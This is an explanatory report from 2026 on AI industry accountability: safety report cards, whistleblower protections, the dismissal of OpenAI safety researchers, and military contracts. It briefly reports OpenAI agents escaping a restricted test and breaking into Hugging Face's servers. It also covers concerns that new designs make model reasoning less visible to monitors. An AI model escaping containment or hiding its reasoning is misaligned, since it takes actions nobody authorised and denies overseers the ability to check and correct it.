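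Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the institute, thinks they do. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), he says that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and takes the companies' willingness to answer as a sign that they care. He made a similar claim to Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, citing Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of improvement.

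Companies answer the Future of Life Institute's questions more often than they used to. Two of six replied in substance in 2024, and three of seven (OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI) did in the summer of 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Five of eight replied that winter and five of nine in 2026. The number of replies has stopped growing for now, since Meta joined just as xAI dropped out. Replying takes little effort and raises a company's grade, so the replies show that companies care about the grade at least a little. Nobody outside the companies can check what Tegmark heard about their internal discussions, and he has an interest in believing it.

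Research on environmental ratings gives some reason to expect that report cards could influence AI companies. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred companies that a rating agency had graded on their environmental record, for investors who wanted to avoid polluters. Companies with poor records might improve for reasons other than the rating, so Chatterji and Toffel looked at what happened when the agency greatly expanded its coverage and rated many companies for the first time. Those that received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. The improvement came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and from those that had cheap ways to improve.

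AI companies' grades are consistent with the idea that companies improve where it is cheap to do so. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, Anthropic rose from D+ to B+ in the domain now called information sharing, Google DeepMind from D to B- and OpenAI from D- to B-. The penalty for ignoring the first survey explains at most one step of these gains. All three companies' grades for safety frameworks also rose by at least four steps. Publishing a document costs a rich company little. Developing a credible way to control superhuman AI would cost a great deal, and no one yet knows how to do it. In that domain, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same grades as in 2024, while OpenAI has risen from D- to D+.

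The comparison fails for the lowest-rated companies, which Chatterji and Toffel would expect to improve the most. Four of the five companies with overall grades in the D range in December 2025 had lower scores seven months later. Mistral and Z.ai, which promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, still had none in June 2026. One likely reason is that investors used the environmental ratings to decide where to put their money, while there is no sign that a comparable amount of money follows the AI Safety Index, which DeepSeek's customers may never have heard of.

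Even Meta's improvement is hard to credit to the grades. The 2026 reviewers linked its new attitude to a change of leadership, and the institute notes that Meta, xAI and the top three companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Chatterji and Toffel's result suggests that grades and laws may reinforce each other, so the Index could matter more once more of its indicators correspond to legal duties, though it would then be very difficult to tell whether the grades or the laws had changed a company's behavior.

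The transparency index is a cleaner test, because its researchers used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Companies had begun submitting their own reports to the researchers, and much of the rise probably came from facts they disclosed for that purpose. This is the best evidence that rating AI companies can change something, though the change was in disclosure, which is what the index rates.

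In 2025 only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, and the average score fell by 17 points. The researchers had made several indicators stricter, which explains some of the fall. But Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM and the software company Writer gained under the same stricter rules. Anthropic and Mistral both prepared reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

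### An advocate as examiner

The institute campaigns on the issues it grades. It has long called for drastic action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios pointed out that its panel includes several prominent researchers who share that concern. In October 2025 the institute gathered signatures for a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Endorsing the statement is now one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company can improve its grade by supporting the institute's campaign. Answering the institute's survey is another of the ten.

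The effect is probably small. If reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight, these two would make up a fifth of one domain, or about 3% of the overall score. Z.ai's chief executive was the only head of a rated company to sign the statement, and Z.ai still got a D for information sharing. The institute would still do well to drop the statement from the list, because any company with a bad grade can easily use it as a reason to dismiss the rest.

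The panel's pessimism affects the grades more than the ranking. A reviewer who believes no company should be building superhuman AI will mark every company down. A less pessimistic panel might have given Anthropic a B, but it would probably still have ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the others. Wang and colleagues, working separately with a different list, also ranked those three highest, with OpenAI first. Campaigners therefore have a weaker case when they quote the C+ as a measure of danger than when they ask why Meta's score is half of Anthropic's.

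OpenAI and Google have defended their safety work in general terms. OpenAI told The Independent that it works with independent experts to build safeguards and tests its models rigorously. Google said its framework sets out how to identify and reduce severe risks before they appear.

### Are open models at a disadvantage?

Mistral, which came last, objected to the method. It releases the weights of its models, so customers can run and modify them on their own computers. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises this approach because the businesses that use an open model decide how to adapt it and can add the safety controls they need. It argued that it is also dangerous to let a few companies judge in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on this because outsiders can examine them.

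Some of the indicators do favour closed models. One is whether a company can stop users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once the weights are public. The reviewers of the first edition criticised Meta because anyone could strip the safeguards from its models and use them to do harm. They saw this as a real danger, so they thought the lower grade was deserved. The Index gives little credit for the benefit Mistral describes, since access for outside researchers counts only as part of a broader indicator on support for their work. In every area of the transparency index, by contrast, the five developers that release their weights outscored the eight that do not.

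Releasing open weights explains little of Mistral's position, though. Alibaba also releases them, but it got a C- for current harms, the domain that includes the safeguards indicator, while Mistral got an F. Mistral also failed in governance, risk assessment and safety frameworks. It could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy without closing its models.

### Documents and conduct

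The index's most serious weakness, which the institute admits, is that it relies on what companies disclose, cannot verify most of it, and has to assume that official reports are true. It leaves out how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they hardly ever publish the details. The institute also concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture, which David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, blamed when he resigned. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (August 2026) cautioned buyers that the grades are averaged opinions, and that a good grade does not show how a model will behave once a business installs it. It also reported that OpenAI models had recently escaped from a restricted cybersecurity test. A few weeks earlier, the panel had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence up to 3 June.

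Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in 2026, even though the company had retreated from its pledge to pause development. Reviewers judged its framework the most detailed of all, and this outweighed the weaker pledge. One reviewer wrote in the same edition that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Because reviewers choose their own weights, readers can't tell how much the retreat lowered the grade. A campaigner who cited only the grade would report that Anthropic's framework had improved.

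A company can also draw criticism by being open. OpenAI was the only one to disclose how outside testing related to its own use of new models. It admitted that the testing finished only after staff had been using a model widely for some time, and reviewers criticised the delay. Companies that disclosed nothing on the subject gave reviewers less to criticise, although OpenAI's overall grade for risk assessment did not suffer. Johnston raised the same problem about campaigns that punish the companies willing to speak.

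The institute tries to grade companies on what they have done, not only on their written policies. Reviewers gave xAI a failing grade on current harms after reports that people had used its model Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. They lowered Meta's governance grade because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, although its written whistleblowing policy was reasonable. The staff could include such facts in the grading sheets only because someone had made them public, often through investigative journalism. That journalism depends heavily on people inside the companies being free to talk.

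## The Right to Warn letter and staff freedom to speak

An AI company's contracts can forbid current and former employees from criticising it in public. In May 2024 the American news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI soon backed down. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked all the leading AI companies to let staff speak about the technology's risks.

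Two disputes in the autumn of 2026 tested how far the companies had moved towards letting staff speak freely. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after an inquiry into a leak, and some of Google DeepMind's British staff found that their contracts barred them for life from criticising Google.

### Equity in exchange for silence

OpenAI pays its employees partly in equity, which vests in stages. Vested equity is normally the employee's to keep, much like wages already paid. But OpenAI's exit papers allowed the company to cancel it if a departing employee declined to sign a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company for life. People who signed could not disclose that the clause existed, which helps explain why the public had not heard of it.

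Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he stood to lose at nearly $2 million and notes that the law gave him little protection.

After the Vox report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. The company also began removing some of the harsher language from its agreements. The concession was small because, by OpenAI's own account, it was giving up a threat it had never carried out. Current employees had a personal interest in the matter, since they also held equity and would face the same agreements when they left.

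### The letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including five former OpenAI employees. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, endorsed the letter.

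The signatories argue that AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies have only weak obligations to share this knowledge with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have a financial interest in avoiding oversight. Until governments supervise them effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Confidentiality agreements prevent those employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't solve this because they mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and no law yet covers many of the risks that worry the signatories.

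They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let staff raise those concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
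4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, which would have to tolerate leaks in some circumstances. The signatories tried to make it acceptable by agreeing that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go straight to the public, so a company that wanted to keep its secrets would have a reason to build the channel. But the letter leaves open who would decide whether a channel was adequate or had failed, and employees and employers are likely to disagree about both.

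### Did the signatories have anything to reveal?

*What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day in the technology newsletter Platformer, criticised the lack of specifics. In a New York Times article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo made only one concrete complaint, which concerned Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Some employees thought that Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into it before anyone had tested the model properly, which the company denied. The Platformer piece complained that people who sign such letters seldom connect their general alarm to their companies' decisions or explain what safe development would look like.

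He also accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signatories' charges were thin. That is a fair defence of their silence on particular incidents, but not of their vagueness about safe development, since a former employee can describe a good testing process without revealing any company's secrets. Still, the case for letting staff speak doesn't depend on these thirteen having a scandal to report. The author agreed that people inside AI companies ought to be able to discuss what they were seeing.

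The letter's lack of detail made it easy to answer in general terms. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, it also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a safety committee led by members of its board and its safety leaders.

### Hotlines and published policies

A company hotline meets only part of the letter's request for an anonymous channel. The signatories wanted staff to be able to verify their anonymity and to raise concerns with regulators and an independent organisation as well as the board. Employees whose concerns are about management have little reason to trust a hotline that management runs.

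Some companies have also published whistleblowing policies, which tell staff whom they may approach and how the company will protect them. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of the companies on its report card, only OpenAI had published its policy in full, and only after the press exposed its exit agreements. But Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement showed that a good policy does not guarantee good conduct.

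Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company would not enforce old clauses against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

Promises not to retaliate are hard to judge because a company can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation,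 and that remaining employees will draw their own conclusions.

### What the law protects

American whistleblower law developed in response to scandals. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. Federal law therefore protects private employees mainly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. A separate federal act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking.

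In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it's unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, fills some of the gap. It requires large developers to give the staff who deal with catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report them inside the company. But according to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects safety disclosures only when the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An employee who feared a model would help a criminal shut down one hospital might not be protected.

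Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI company employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", even if no law has been broken. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would also cover security lapses through which foreign entities could acquire AI technology. Workers would need only a reasonable belief that the problem was real, and would have six years to bring a claim. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, but it offers whistleblowers no financial reward, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for securities fraud.

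The bill has made little progress despite wide support. In June 2025, Chuck Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. A year later, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November.

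Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, so Republicans will lose control of the Senate in January. Grassley's bill will lapse then unless it passes first, though the protections may return in other legislation. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a House draft by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that included whistleblower protections but would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the pair's frontier AI bill to override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte.

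### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni were particularly concerned with the chain of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers, which people can read to check what the model is doing. Before joining OpenAI, they led a 2025 paper urging companies to preserve people's ability to do this.

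The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

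Korbak and Greenblatt were also in touch because both were involved in an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let the testing organisation METR carry it out, with Korbak as its technical contact, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. The two men exchanged messages on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access.

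On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry and, according to Balesni, its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Security staff questioned several employees and asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. On 1 October OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

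OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not list them. The company called the matter a "significant breach of trust" (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). It also denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

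The three published their reply on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they were The Information's source, and say that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Each of them had heard a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He had been the company's contact with METR, and says he tried to follow policies that were still being written during the investigation.
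- Balesni says it was for talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang says it was for repeatedly opening an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She says she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

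In later reporting, OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information.

Outsiders can't check either side's account. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the people who sent the deleted messages can't use them to clear themselves. The company had reason to worry about its secrets, since its model designs may help decide who wins a very expensive race. In the weeks before the later reporting, the authorities had also arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms. OpenAI questioned other employees too, but the reports name only these three as dismissed. Wiblin found the reasons for the dismissals weak and thought they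 were probably pretexts because they differed from one another. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have been quicker to dismiss them because they were persistent critics. The public evidence fits that possibility about as well as either side's version. Balesni has said that part of him wishes the cause was only a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

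The 2024 principles would not settle the case either. They protect open criticism only if staff protect trade secrets, so the outcome would depend on whether the three researchers disclosed any. Grassley's bill might not have helped much. It mainly covers disclosures to the government and within the company, so messages to a private auditor might fall outside it, and the researchers would still have had to show why OpenAI dismissed them.

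A clear rule on contact with outsiders would have helped more. Anthropic announced one in October when it gave METR staff access to its systems. Under this rule, Anthropic employees should share information with METR, except in listed categories that include model architectures. With such a rule, Korbak could have discussed the agents' logs without guessing what was allowed, and everyone would have known not to discuss new designs. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out its own rule, keep its models' reasoning readable and honour its promise to embed outside evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, which would weaken any outside evaluation that depends on staff being candid.

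### A lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise the company for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just resigned, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said that it made no exception for whistleblowing. He had made a formal whistleblowing disclosure about it in September, without result.

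Liguori's interview prompted current staff in Britain to read their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that on 30 October an executive told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the post-employment ban from new hires' contracts. New employees still may not disparage the company while they work there, and Google did not say whether it would amend existing contracts.

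NDTV reported that current staff want Google to remove the clause from those contracts as well. Their request is reasonable, because Google's managers could change their minds about enforcing it. Google has reason to keep its promise, since suing a former researcher for criticising the company would attract far more criticism. But if Google never intends to use the clause, it would lose little by deleting it.

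British law already makes part of the clause unenforceable. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it bars the worker from making a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of failure, including crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and dangers to health or safety. The Act sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling an employer or a regulator.

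Section 43J cancels only the part of the clause that conflicts with this right. If a DeepMind researcher revealed test results showing that a model was likely to endanger people's health, and met the Act's other conditions, Google could not rely on the clause. The researcher would not need to show that Google had broken the law, which makes the British rule broader than the American ones the Right to Warn signatories complained about. But a former employee who said only that Google was developing AI too fast, or should not work with armies, would be giving an opinion about conduct that may be legal, so Section 43J probably would not override the clause.

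Few employees can tell in advance which side of that line they will fall on. Suppose a former researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that speaking out will lead to a legal dispute costing £200,000. The expected cost is £10,000, and the researcher gains nothing personally. A clause can therefore keep people quiet even if Google would probably lose in court. One employee suggested that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was to intimidate.

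### The four principles in December 2026

The table compares four leading companies with what the Right to Warn signatories asked for. "Unknown" means that public statements and reporting on these disputes do not settle the point, so a company may have a policy that those sources do not mention.

| Principle | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism over risks | Withdrew the threat to vested equity in 2024 and began removing harsher terms; current wording unknown | Dropped the post-employment ban for new hires; says it won't enforce it against leavers; existing contracts unchanged | Said in 2024 that it would not enforce old clauses against safety concerns; current wording unknown | Has enforced a non-disparagement agreement; current wording unknown |
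| Verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous company hotline; independent route unknown | Internal channels to senior leaders; anonymity and independent route unknown | Unknown | Has a written whistleblowing policy; anonymity and independent route unknown |
| Open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Says it did not dismiss staff for speaking out; dismissed researchers say colleagues are now afraid | Says it encourages open dialogue; some British staff fear reprisals | Has a rule on what staff may share with METR; rules on public criticism unknown | Unknown |
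| No retaliation for going public after other channels fail | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

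## Staff and customer protest over military use

Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who made Google's lifetime ban on criticism public, had resigned over the company's military work. In 2018, Google gave up a Pentagon contract after staff protested. In April 2026, it agreed to let the American military use its AI on classified networks, although more than 600 employees had asked it to refuse.

Both campaigns took place at Google and raised similar objections, so comparing them helps show what staff pressure depends on. Between the two campaigns, Google dropped its promise not to build weapons, its rivals took military contracts, and the Pentagon began to punish Anthropic for limiting how the military could use its models.

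### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's role in it, and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Managers first defended the contract, then chose not to renew it. Google also published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That year it dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, a decision Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) attributes to the principles.

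The Google staff who opposed Project Maven had several advantages. They objected to one contract with a known purpose, so managers could satisfy them by letting it expire. Laura Nolan, who resigned over the project, says that tech workers had more influence before companies began cutting costs and laying people off. Google's staff could also organise on internal mailing lists and an internal social network, which Google has since shut down. The government did not treat Google's departure as a threat to national security.

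The Maven project continued after Google left. Palantir now supplies the system, and the military has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

### The weapons clause disappears

Google kept its promise on weapons in its principles for more than six years and removed it on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed. According to Turner, the company now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. He objects that unless a principle rules something out in advance, a company can always find a reason to accept the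 next contract. He is right that the old list gave staff something definite to hold managers to.

OpenAI and Meta also relaxed their limits on military use, and Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a freedom of information lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". By then few people in the industry still argued that an AI company should refuse all military work. The 2026 dispute concerned two particular uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

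### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had gone further into military work than most of its rivals. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. But Anthropic's contracts excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that AI can sometimes undermine democratic values and that some uses are beyond what today's technology can do safely and reliably.

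In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Critics of the phrase point out that the law permits much of what worries them. For example, government agencies can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and use AI to analyse it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to describe what happened next. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

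The two sides describe Anthropic's limits differently. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that the company would not allow its software to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. He argued that because the department's suppliers are largely weapons developers, a product they can't use for their work is a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview. Amodei names only the two exclusions and says Anthropic has never objected to a particular military operation. But the government told the court that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

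Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts split over them. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude, Anthropic's model, might refuse a task during an operation, and did not require proof of bad intent. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already fixed the refusals the government cited.

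Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the decision threatens any developer that wants to limit what the military does with its models. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can keep a promise about safe use "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

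### Rivals' staff and ChatGPT's customers

Employees of Anthropic's competitors supported it. Nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. On 9 March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief backing Anthropic's lawsuit. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was among them, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

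The New York Times reported that the brief added to some Pentagon officials' concerns about relying on Google, which had abandoned them in 2018. Staff protest therefore made Google a less attractive supplier for a few weeks, but it did not change the terms the Pentagon wanted.

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, but it announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day Hegseth's ultimatum ran out. It claimed that its contract protected the same limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers began a boycott of ChatGPT called QuitGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

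The boycott may not have caused the apology, because staff were protesting at the same time and OpenAI may have worried more about losing them. The number of people who join a boycott is also a poor measure of lost income. Some may never have paid for ChatGPT, and others may return within weeks. Deleting the app does not cancel a subscription, so even an accurate count of deletions would not show what OpenAI lost. The company kept the contract, which suggests that it could bear whatever it lost.

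### Google's classified contract

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, wrote to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive. They asked for more than Anthropic's two limits, arguing that Google should refuse all classified work because it could never know what the military was doing with its models on a secret network. Google signed the contract the same day.

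A contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". It says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". But Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions, and it must adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, says in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that "should not" has no legal force, so the Pentagon could ignore the sentence without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, adds that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety systems. OpenAI's contract also seemed to Bullock to include a real guarantee against some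 kinds of surveillance, but the company has published only part of the text.

Google said that the contract extended an existing agreement and that the company still supported the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. After the resignations in October, a spokesperson said that Google reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, which include human oversight and respect for international law (Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*). The Pentagon's main argument is urgency, and Michael has said that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

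The norm against these two uses still exists by Finnemore and Sikkink's test, since Google felt it had to endorse the norm. Google's review does stop some projects, and Turner reports that the company withdrew from bidding for a drone contract. But reviewers can only judge the uses described to them before signing. Once the Pentagon has a general-purpose model on a closed network, Google makes no further decisions about its use that it could review.

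There is no public evidence that Google's models choose targets. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone, but he was concerned that the contract would set the terms for more capable systems. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the BBC that it is almost impossible for human operators to check AI recommendations properly when they have to approve hundreds of targets in little time.

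### An attempt from inside

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop the contract. His published account names several people who have not given their own versions, so it gives only one side of some private conversations.

Turner thought petitions and even a hundred resignations would fail, because Google had learned how to withstand them. He believed a few people mattered far more to the company, above all Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project. In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind had all signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner organised a petition in which about 250 colleagues asked Dean to oppose the deal, and he persuaded Dean to sign the Anthropic brief.

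He also drafted 25 pages of contract terms to give Dean something specific to ask for. A seven-member review body under the chief scientist would advise on contracts, with two seats for Google Cloud, which sells the services. Managers could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would list each time they did. Reviews could delay a contract by at most ten days.

Turner showed the plan to experts in military and surveillance law, who liked it. He had lunch with Dean on 17 March, but Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Their deputies told him that an assessment would take months, and Google signed before the end of April. Some senior managers had assured him that the company would never accept such terms.

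Turner resigned. When he published his account in July, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) takes its title from Mayrhofer's parting criticism. Dean left Google in August, but nothing public connects his departure to the contract.

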